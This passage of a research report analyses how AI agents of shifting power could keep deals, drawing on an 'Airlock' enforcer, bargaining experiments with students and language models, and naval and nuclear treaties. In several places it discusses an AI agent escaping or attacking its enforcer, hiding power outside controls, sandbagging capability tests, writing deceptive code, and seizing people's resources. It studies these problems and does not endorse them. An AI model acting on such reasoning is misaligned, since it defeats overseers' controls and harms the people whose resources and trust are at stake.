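### Power outside the gate

Suppose an Airlock controls the resource that R and D share, and its contract leaves D 65% of every round's yield. R cannot divert D's payments, because the Airlock would refuse the request. But after its rise, R has a reason to break the deal because it could win a fight, and it doesn't need the Airlock's permission to start one. It could use chips outside the Airlock to attack the machine, or seize the resource. Unless the Airlock makes such attacks harder, R still does better by fighting.

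Ciliberto and colleagues assume that the agent can affect what the contract protects only through the Airlock. If the agent can also affect it in other ways, the Airlock's records may stop matching the world, or its models may no longer cover everything that can happen. One could extend the models to include whatever the agent might do outside the Airlock. But if R could attack at any moment, no operation would be provably safe, and the Airlock would have to refuse every request.

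As with the two-line program, R would therefore have to put enough of its power under the Airlock's control that it could not gain by using the rest to fight. The contract could require R to buy all new chips through the Airlock, which would hold the passwords needed to use them. R might still find a way to make the chips it kept outside the Airlock twice as useful.

### Which deals need a stronger enforcer

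Two agents of similar strength could already use some of these tools for deals that end before the balance of power changes. They could trade inventions through an enclave or exchange digital assets through an Airlock, which would serve as the trusted third party that fair exchange requires. D could test R's abilities inside an enclave without seeing R's weights or showing R the questions beforehand, though R could still underperform on purpose.

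Agents could also hire each other under contracts like the travel example. Most of today's agents are much weaker than the banks, cloud companies and courts that help enforce such contracts. Two agents that distrust each other can still rely on a host that neither could overpower during the job.

A permanent 35/65 split is different because the host, like the holder of a bond, must be able to resist R in every later round. If several hosts shared the task, R would have to defeat more than one of them, but a fast-growing R might eventually do so.

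Some enforcers can be weaker than R, as long as they act before R can disable them. One example is a device that destroys R's deposited chips when someone attacks D. Leskelä notes that simple automatic devices are easier to verify than intelligent agents, but they cannot encode complicated agreements and may react to false alarms. False alarms caused by unusual weather have nearly triggered nuclear launches.

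Leskelä also considers an arbiter, a system with far more computing power than the agents it serves. The agents would build it together so that none could secretly bias it, and it would judge whether each of them meant to keep its promises. Its computing power would have to grow as theirs did. For R and D, an arbiter is worth having only if it uses less than the surplus from peace, which is a tenth of the yield each round. If it had to be much stronger than R, it could easily use more.

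The drawbacks of an arbiter might be acceptable if the agents needed it only for a short, unstable period at the start, as Leskelä suggests they might. R and D would need it for longer because R's advantage is permanent. Unless R gives up the power to break the deal before the arbiter shuts down, R will have the same reason to break it afterward.

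## Experiments with people and AI models

The formal argument assumes that D works out what it could get by fighting and acts on the answer. In two sets of experiments, students played games in which the odds shifted between rounds, much as they do for R and D. Researchers have also tested contracts, mediators and readable programs on AI models, but in games where no player grows stronger.

### A longer future led to more fighting

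Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, had students in anonymous pairs divide a resource worth $1 a round. R made an offer, and D either accepted it or fought. A fight cost each player 20 cents, and the winner took the whole dollar in that round and every later one. As in the running example, R's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from then on.

After each round, a computer decided at random whether the pair would play another. The chance of another round, which has the same effect as a discount factor, was 0.7 in one version and 0.3 in the other, and 36 students played each version. When the chance is 0.7, fighting at once is worth about $2.13 to D. Accepting is worth at most $1.56, even if R gives up the whole first dollar, because R will later leave D with only what it could then get by fighting. D should therefore always fight. When the chance is 0.3, fighting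 is worth only 80 cents, and R can buy D off by offering 73 cents in the first round.

Each student played against 11 others, and then against all of them again. The first time through, D fought in the first round 54% of the time with the longer future and 55% with the shorter one. The second time, the rates were 63% and 51%. That gap could be due to chance, but it was much clearer when R made a generous offer of at least 70 cents. In those cases, D fought 61% of the time with the longer future and 35% with the shorter one.

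Behaviour moved closer to the theory's predictions with practice but stayed far from them. Under the theory, D should never have fought in the short version and should always have fought in the other. Some of the extra fighting in the short version happened because R offered too little, an average of 56 cents at first and 63 cents later, when 73 was needed.

In repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a longer future usually helps cooperation, because a player who cheats loses more. Here it makes cooperation harder, because D has more rounds in which to suffer from R's strength. In the running example, likewise, R could offer D enough to prevent a fight despite the sudden jump in R's odds if the discount factor were below about 0.59 instead of 0.9. Giving two AI agents a longer relationship could therefore make a fight more likely if one of them is about to overtake the other.

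### Binding promises and even splits

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested several possible remedies on 470 students in Nanjing. In each of the game's two stages, a rising player, R, offers a declining player, D, part of a pot of 10 tokens. If D fights at either stage, the winner gets all 20 tokens, whatever the players agreed earlier, and each player loses 5 tokens. D's chance of winning falls from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second.

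Fighting immediately is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to D. R can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to add anything in the second, when a fight is worth only 1 token to D. So D should fight immediately.

Each student played 20 games, usually with a new partner every time. Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature of the game at a time.

| Version | Prediction | How often D fought in the first stage | How often D fought after R offered all 10 tokens |
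|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| D's first chance of winning is 70%, not 80% | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| R's promise for the second stage is binding | Peace | 44.3% | – |
| Players exchange messages for two minutes first | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Players keep the same partner and role | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |

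R behaved much as the theory predicts. In the original game, it offered an average of 8.3 tokens in the first stage and about half a token in the second. R also announced a plan for the second stage in advance, but non-binding plans had no measurable effect on whether D fought.

In the original game, D fought less often than predicted. An offer of 10 tokens guarantees D half of the total, whereas fighting gives D an 80% chance of gaining 15 and a 20% chance of losing 5. Abbink and colleagues suggest that D may have disliked the risk or thought the split fair. But when fighting cost only 1 token, D fought about as often after an even offer of 10 as after a smaller one.

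Binding promises reduced fighting by much less than the theory predicts. One reason is that R often promised too little. It offered a total of less than 11 tokens in 42% of cases, and D fought in 60% of those. But D also fought in 32% of the cases where R offered 11 or more. (At exactly 11, fighting costs D nothing on average.)

Being able to make a binding promise should have raised R's payoff from −1 to 9. In practice, R earned 3.7 without this ability and 3.6 with it, while D's earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. This is a problem for any remedy that R has to set up at its own expense. A program or bond can make R's promise credible, but R may still offer too little and end up in a fight, or offer so much that it gains nothing.

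Conversation helped more, even though nothing the players said was binding. Many pairs seem to have agreed on an even split, with D getting either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. Splitting both stages required D to trust R, because R could have kept everything in the second stage at little risk. When the players could exchange messages, D fought after 31% of first-stage offers of 5 tokens, compared with 66% when they couldn't.

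Playing with the same partner also helped, but these pairs went through R's whole rise in power 20 times. If R exploited D in one game, D could fight at the start of the next, when its chance of winning was back to 80%. In the running example R rises only once, so D has no later game in which to retaliate.

D fought less in the version with a smaller shift in power, which gives some support to handing over capability. But the experimenters set the size of the shift. Neither experiment let players bargain over power itself, which Tingley suggested as a laboratory test of Chadefaux's remedy. The stakes were also small. Students in the main Nanjing sessions earned about $10 for an hour, so their choices are a poor guide to what an agent would do if it expected a permanent loss.

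### Six language models and four mechanisms

AI agents may care less than students do about even splits. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play games in which each player gains by defecting but all would do better if everyone cooperated. They told each model to maximise its own points. When nothing encouraged cooperation, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games.

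The six players were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Much stronger models have come out since. The six players made more than 50,000 decisions in five games. Four were social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a common fund. The fifth, a stag hunt, served as a check, because a player does best by cooperating when the others cooperate too.

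The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. The scores below cover the four dilemmas and range from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Mechanism | How it works | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with 80% probability after each round | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Simple reputation | Players change partners and see each new partner's recent record | 0.321 | – |
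| Extended reputation | They also see how the partner's earlier partners behaved | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts change what a player gains from defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, if a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. The payment works much like a forfeited bond.

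A mediator resembles the joint successor with Dai's fallback clause. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Neither player then risks anything by delegating. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which proposal to use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, between 80% and 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate.

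The trust game comes closest to D's situation. One player decides whether to invest, and the other can share the returns or keep them. Contracts were harder to write for this game. Claude's proposed contracts made cooperation an equilibrium 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts. For repetition and extended reputation, this requires that players are likely enough to play again. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the gaps between the scores depend largely on how well the models used each mechanism. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts did well because the new incentives are explicit, whereas under a reputation system each model has to work out what a partner's history means.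 He cautions that the ranking applies only to the versions tested and that a better-designed reputation system might do much better.

The models shared the gains unequally even when scores were high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56.

The main difficulty in applying this result to R and D is that CoopEval's own software enforces the contracts and carries out the mediators' plans, so no player can grow strong enough to refuse a payment or take back a decision it has delegated. The experiment shows that language models can often design and accept a useful agreement when an enforcer already exists, but it does not test whether the enforcer would remain effective as R gained power.

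### Selection among the models

People tend to keep using AI agents that earn more and drop those that earn less. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of each model and calculated how the population would change over 1,000 steps. At each step, models that scored above average came to make up a larger share of the population.

With no mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated often, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose almost to the level of full cooperation, and selection tended to remove the models that handled the mechanism badly. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best move but chose at random anyway, to stay unpredictable.

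In the common-fund game with contracts, the Qwen model had the second-best score early on, in the mixed population, but finished second-worst because its early score depended on opponents that selection later removed.

This result is encouraging for agents that meet as equals under a reliable enforcer. But the calculation only changed how common the six models were, and did not let any of them learn a new strategy. Selection favours players with higher payoffs, so if players could escape their contracts after growing stronger, it would favour those that did.

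### Models that read each other's programs

Commitments in source code work only if D understands R's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this skill on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A language model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

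The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered its accuracy only to 84%, so it was not relying on helpful labels. Models were less accurate at predicting programs that made random choices. An accuracy of 88% would leave D short of the 94% confidence it needs to accept the 35/65 split. Newer models would probably do better, but R would also have far more reason to hide something in its code than the people who wrote these programs had.

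Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while running. After every ten-round match, the models saw the code their opponents had used and could rewrite their own. They did this ten times in each run. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

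The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when the opponent takes one.

The deceptive models made the most attempts to exploit their opponents, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. This gave them little advantage over their opponents. The cooperative models lost a moderate number of points to the other two types. They mostly wrote defences against the tricks they had seen.

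The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The models instead rewrote their programs in response to what happened in earlier matches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models dropped the code-reading parts and settled on simple reciprocal strategies like tit for tat.

Much of the cooperation therefore depended on repeated play rather than on commitments that players had verified in advance. D could not rely on repeated play, because by the time it saw R exploit its new strength, it would be too late. The models could also replace their programs after every match, which R must be unable to do.

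The researchers also calculated which type would spread if successful types became more common, and found that readable code did not reliably select for honesty. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established, depending on the starting mix.

An agent may also cooperate because its partner seems similar to it. Tewolde describes later experiments in which language models generally cooperated more when they received a higher score for their similarity to their partner. It made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or an arbitrary one. If D behaved like this, R could win its trust with a false sign of similarity.

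### Strategies written in plain language

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players write their strategies in ordinary language, which avoids the fragility of formal programs. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' strategies and determines what the dictator's strategy requires.

Glass paired each of nine strategies with every other and with itself, in both roles, which gave 81 decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions in the main tournament. Two other models judged the same pairs and agreed with Opus on 79 and 78 of the 81. They disagreed only about subtle cases, such as whether a strategy was generous enough towards selfish players to deserve punishment.

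The value of money in this game falls as a player gets more of it. A dictator who shares instead of taking everything loses 0.68, while a recipient gains 3.43.

| Strategy | Total score |
|---|---|
| Mirror: share with those who would share with you | 59.1 |
| Coalition: share with cooperators, but not with those who also share with selfish players | 59.0 |
| Chivalry: treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
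| Always share | 48.1 |
| Always take | 40.4 |

The other four strategies, all conditional, scored between 52.9 and 56.3. The selfish strategy did badly because only the player that always shares would share with it.

When two copies of Mirror meet, their rules allow them either to both share or to both take, and the judging model chose sharing. FairBot reaches the same result through Löb's theorem, but Mirror's result depends on how the judging model interprets the text, and another model might interpret it differently.

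Cooperative intentions did not always lead to cooperation. Coalition takes from players that always share, because those players also reward selfish ones. Chivalry defends players that always share by taking from anyone who would exploit them. Coalition and Chivalry therefore take from each other, although both share with Mirror and take from the selfish player.

Glass introduces the game with a story about an advanced civilisation that meets a weaker one, and the advanced civilisation sounds much like R after its rise. But in the tournament, every strategy is the recipient as often as the dictator. A player that was always the dictator would do better to take everything each time, whatever anyone had written, because it would never need another player's generosity.

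R might still share if it expected to later meet an even stronger agent that would read R's strategy and decide how to treat R based on it. With these payoffs, sharing once with D would be worthwhile if it made the stronger agent more than about 20 percentage points more likely to share with R. R has no such reason to share if it expects to remain the strongest agent.

### Agents that learn when to commit

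The language models in these experiments kept the same weights regardless of their payoffs. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) instead trained simpler agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. The environment carries out the proposed actions if every agent commits; otherwise, each agent acts freely.

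In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. When an agreement failed, they defected. They also learned to reject proposals in which they would cooperate while their partner defected, so a stubborn opponent could not exploit them. Agents that learned without a way to commit ended up defecting.

Agents that could agree on payments also did poorly, which is surprising given how well contracts did in CoopEval. Zhu and colleagues explain that, without rules designed for the particular game, these agents failed to find a contract that everyone would accept. The language models in CoopEval could read a description of the game and write a suitable contract straight away.

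Another game by Zhu and colleagues is closer to the problem of R and D. In each round, a player that gives way loses 1 and the other gains 2. If the two take turns, each gains an average of 0.5 a round. But the player that benefits first has no reason to give way in the next round, so agreements that cover one round at a time cannot work. When agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns.

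The method also worked in larger groups of up to ten agents, which agreed on joint plans more than 99% of the time in a game about contributing to a common fund. For these tests, training penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if everyone acted independently. R and D would need someone to train both of them this way, or some other reason to look for terms that suit both.

As in CoopEval, the environment enforces commitments, so an agent can refuse to commit but cannot back out afterwards, however much it would gain. The results suggest that agents can learn to use a reliable commitment device without being altruistic, but they provide little evidence about how to build one that would still bind R after its rise.

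### An experiment with a rising AI agent

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which AI agents bargain while one of them grows stronger. The closest may be *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which draws on the work of Fearon and Powell to study conflict between language models. It examines the models' private reasoning and how they respond to features of their strategic situation.

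Researchers could run such an experiment without much difficulty by giving language models the Nanjing game, with the same payoffs and odds, and seeing whether the models fight more or less often as D than the students did. The researchers would need to try different instructions, because a model told to maximise its own points may behave differently from one told to represent a client or to be fair.

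Researchers could then add each remedy and a way for it to fail. For a capability-indexed share, R and D could agree on a formula before the first stage, and R could be allowed to misreport its strength. For escrow, R could post a bond and try to seize it back after its odds improved. With readable programs, R could occasionally be allowed to replace its code between the stages. If the players handed their decisions to a joint successor, R could secretly keep some of its power outside the merger.

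The chance that R's attempt succeeds could start at zero, as under CoopEval's perfect enforcement, and then rise. With the 35/65 split, D should start refusing the deal when that chance reaches about 6%. If language models in D's position kept accepting such deals at much higher risks, R could exploit them. Even a fairly reliable remedy would not prevent conflict if the models fought at much lower risks.

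## How states have bargained over shifting power

States have faced the same problem as R and D, with far more at stake than students or language models in an experiment. States cannot read each other's source code, so their history is mainly relevant to two of the remedies, giving up capability and merging.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States was richer and had announced that it would build a navy "second to none". Japan was expanding its fleet too. Chadefaux treats the treaty that followed as a bargain over power itself, aimed above all at the fast-growing American navy.

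The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the talks by proposing that nobody build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and that the American, British and Japanese fleets stay in the ratio 10:10:6. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, describes the proposal as dramatic. The final text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

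A ratio of this kind would cap R's strength in the running example. If each agent's chance of winning equalled its share of their combined tonnage, a ratio of 6 to 10 would hold R's chance at 37.5%, just low enough for the 35/65 split to last.

The United States gave up 15 existing capital ships and 11 unfinished ones. Giving up the unfinished ships is closer to what R has to do, which is to give up strength before that strength takes effect. The treaty also made the reductions hard to reverse. A government had six months to make each condemned ship unfit for war, for instance by removing its guns and ammunition, and 18 months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.

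Each government had to report the size and building dates of its replacement ships, but the treaty gave nobody a right to inspect them. Counting battleships hardly required inspection, since the treaty's schedule allowed three years to build one. A ship's weight was harder to judge from outside, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their limit.

Japan had wanted a ratio of 10 to 7 but accepted less in return for a freeze on American and British fortifications in much of the Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw an advantage in limiting the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Similarly, agreeing on a ratio of chips would not by itself settle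 the relative power of two AI agents, because the odds in a conflict would also depend on where and how each could use its chips.

The treaty also shifted the competition to cruisers, because it limited their size but not their number. A conference on the problem failed in 1927, and Hall (1982), in a doctoral thesis on naval limitation, places the low point of Anglo-American relations just after it. In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on cruiser limits in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which also postponed building replacement battleships until after 1936.

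Many Japanese army officers and right-wing politicians regarded the London agreement as treason, and a gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi later that year. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty. The ambassador's note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, called for an end to the ratio system. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, answered that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal armaments.

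Japan proposed a "common upper limit" for every navy. Davis (1936), speaking for the American delegation, rejected it, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, American and British leaders took this calmly because they expected to win any arms race. The treaty lapsed at the end of the year, a little over 13 years after it took effect.

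Japan ended the treaty even though the United States had the greatest capacity to outgrow it. Japan's aims had changed, and its navy no longer accepted second place. But ending the treaty freed the United States to build. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70%, and Japan attacked in December 1941, before most of the new ships were ready. D would have the same reason to attack before its rival grew stronger, though an American oil embargo was also pushing Japan towards war.

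### The European Coal and Steel Community

After 1945, France feared a German recovery. The occupying powers had capped West German steel production, but the cap would last only as long as they were willing to enforce it. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to place their coal and steel industries under a shared High Authority. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed the plan, wanted to make war between France and Germany "not only unthinkable but materially impossible".

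Chadefaux points out that the arrangement let Germany's economy grow, whereas the Versailles treaty of 1919 had tried to restrain that growth. The arrangement was meant to keep the growth from becoming a sudden military advantage. Germany therefore had less to gain from leaving than it would have had under a permanent limit on its output.

The High Authority could monitor production and fine offenders, but it had no police or soldiers and relied on the members' courts to collect the fines. Chadefaux argues that monitoring was still useful because it would give early warning of a breach, and the rules were so precise that nobody could pass off a sustained violation as a mistake. Such a warning helps D only if it arrives while D can still win a fight or find allies.

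The Community merged two industries, but the states that owned them kept their own governments and armies, and the mines and steelworks stayed where they were. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan to pool the armies as well. West Germany could in principle have taken back the Ruhr steelworks, just as R could seize shared chips in its own building, an option that a full merger would remove.

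The treaty expired in 2002 after its full 50 years, by which time the wider European institutions had absorbed its work. France and Germany did not fight, but it is hard to say how much the Community contributed to that. American troops were stationed in West Germany, both countries feared the Soviet Union, and France had nuclear weapons from 1960. The members also wanted the trade, as Chadefaux acknowledges.

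### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine could not use the warheads because Moscow still controlled the launch codes, but it might have gained control of them in time. Ukraine was therefore the side whose nuclear power might grow, although Russia was much stronger in most other respects.

Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads in stages. Under a January 1994 agreement with Russia and the United States, it was to send at least 200 of them to Russia within ten months for dismantling. Over the same months, Russia was to supply Ukraine's power stations with fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Each side could count what the other delivered. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996.

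Ukraine also wanted protection afterwards. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to go to the United Nations Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. Nobody promised to defend Ukraine, Russia could veto any Council action, and no country deposited anything it would lose by breaking its word.

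Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The exchange of warheads for fuel had worked because each side wanted the other's next delivery. Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to last after the deliveries ended, when Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Ukraine had made the kind of concession Chadefaux warns about, one large enough to give the side making it reason to fear the future.

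The case is better evidence that Russia's promises were weak, since Russia gave up little by making them and remained free to break them later. It does not prove that Ukraine could have protected itself by keeping the warheads. Ukraine would have had to break Moscow's control over them and pay for their upkeep, probably under sanctions, and Russia might have attacked before Ukraine succeeded.

### Bargains that leave no trace

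All three arrangements are famous because governments negotiated them in public. Chadefaux argues that most bargains over power are less visible. A state that expects its growth to provoke a rival may choose not to grow. In the eighteenth century, for example, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid alarming the British. Such restraint causes no crisis and often leaves no document, so historians undercount it.

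Suppose that 100 dangerous shifts in power are coming. In 80 cases the rising state quietly holds back, in 15 the two sides sign a treaty, and in 5 they fight. A historian who finds only the treaties and the wars will conclude that a quarter of such shifts end in war, when the true figure is 5%. One who studies only the wars will find no successful bargains. Chadefaux quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was right, we can't infer from this how often a shift in power leads to war.

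The argument has its own weakness, because almost any peace can be counted as a success. Chadefaux uses it to answer the objection that states very rarely go to war to forestall an imminent attack. States may negotiate the danger away, as he suggests, or the danger may never have been great. Telling these apart requires evidence that the rising state changed its plans because of its rival. Choiseul's navy and the half-built American battleships provide some of that evidence.

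### What the statistics show

Statistical studies can include the pairs of states that stayed at peace, but they need some measure of what leaders expected. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) builds a model that forecasts each state's future power. It finds that the higher a state's forecast chance of winning a future war, the more likely another state is to start a war against it now.

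An earlier regression by Gartzke and Westerwinter, discussed in *Relax, Tensors Are Here* (2015), estimated expected changes in capability by extending past trends, and also found that these changes made war more likely. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* objects that such work treats every pair of states as independent, so a single crisis that draws in ten countries can look like many separate pieces of evidence.

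Shifts in power may have only a small effect on conflict between states. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online course, examines pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 that were neighbours or included a major power. Larger shifts in relative capability in the following year predicted more military disputes, but the chapter calls the practical difference "negligible".

The average shift in those data was only 0.08. If R's and D's odds matched their shares of capability, a jump in R's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7 would score about 0.82. The history of states therefore contains very few shifts like the one in the running example, and under Powell's condition, small shifts should have only a weak effect. The chapter also groups minor disputes with wars and looks only one year ahead. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows mathematically that a slow shift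 can cause war if it goes on long enough.

In *Unfair Fights*, Schub studies which expected shifts in power are most dangerous, using 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes and 16 shifts among major powers. The baseline probability of a preventive conflict was 16%. The probability was on average 21 percentage points higher when the declining state was overwhelmingly stronger than its rival, like the United States facing Iraq, than when the two were roughly equal, like Egypt and Iraq. Schub argues that a much stronger state loses less by fighting and can be surer of winning, so a smaller shift is enough to make it attack. All of his cases involve an expected shift, so they cannot show how much more likely conflict is with such a shift than without one.

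If the same holds for AI agents, R is in most danger when it is still far weaker than D. A dominant agent might attack a newcomer over an expected gain in power that it would tolerate in an equal.

Powell, in a survey chapter written before these studies, found the strongest statistical support in American state politics. For example, a party that expects to lose the legislature but keep the governorship is more likely to let the governor veto single budget items. He doubted that this revealed much about places with weak institutions, and called the importance of shifting power "an open question". The later studies strengthen the case that expected shifts in power contribute to war, but none tests whether giving up capability prevents it.

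The missing bargains bias these studies too. If states hold back whenever growing stronger would provoke an attack, the shifts that do occur are mostly ones their rivals would tolerate, so power shifts will look safer than they are.

### Where AI agents would differ

Speed is the clearest difference. Japan's two years' notice was shorter than the time it took to build a battleship, so its rivals could respond before a new Japanese fleet existed. An AI developer can release several generations of models in two years. A notice period for R would have to be shorter than the time R needs to gain a decisive advantage, which may be only weeks, and D would have to be able to respond just as fast.

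Debs and Monteiro argue in *When do power shifts lead to war* that a state will not begin a military programme that its rivals can see and would attack. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that fully visible arming therefore never leads to preventive war. R and D still fight in the running example because R cannot call off its rise. A state that can hide its programme may try to do so, and its rivals may attack on suspicion. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

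A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a shipyard, but a better training method is much easier to hide. D could therefore count R's chips correctly and still attack when R was not gaining power, or fail to notice when it was.

Outside powers affected all three cases. American troops helped keep the peace around the Coal and Steel Community, whereas the United States and Britain had not committed to fighting for Ukraine. Outside help can also cause a shift in power. Powell cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, in which changes in foreign support often coincided with the end of the fighting. Developers, cloud companies or governments could enforce a deal between AI agents, or upset the balance of power by supplying one side with chips.

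States may also settle a shift in power by taking from a third party. Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria. The two states and Prussia then restored the balance among themselves by each taking part of Poland. The AI agents R and D could likewise settle their differences by taking resources that belong to people.

Leadership changes undid promises in Japan over about twelve years and in Russia over about twenty. A developer could replace R much more often. If it replaced R ten times soon after R's rise, each new version could have at most about a 0.6% chance of betraying D to keep the total risk within the 6% that D can accept.
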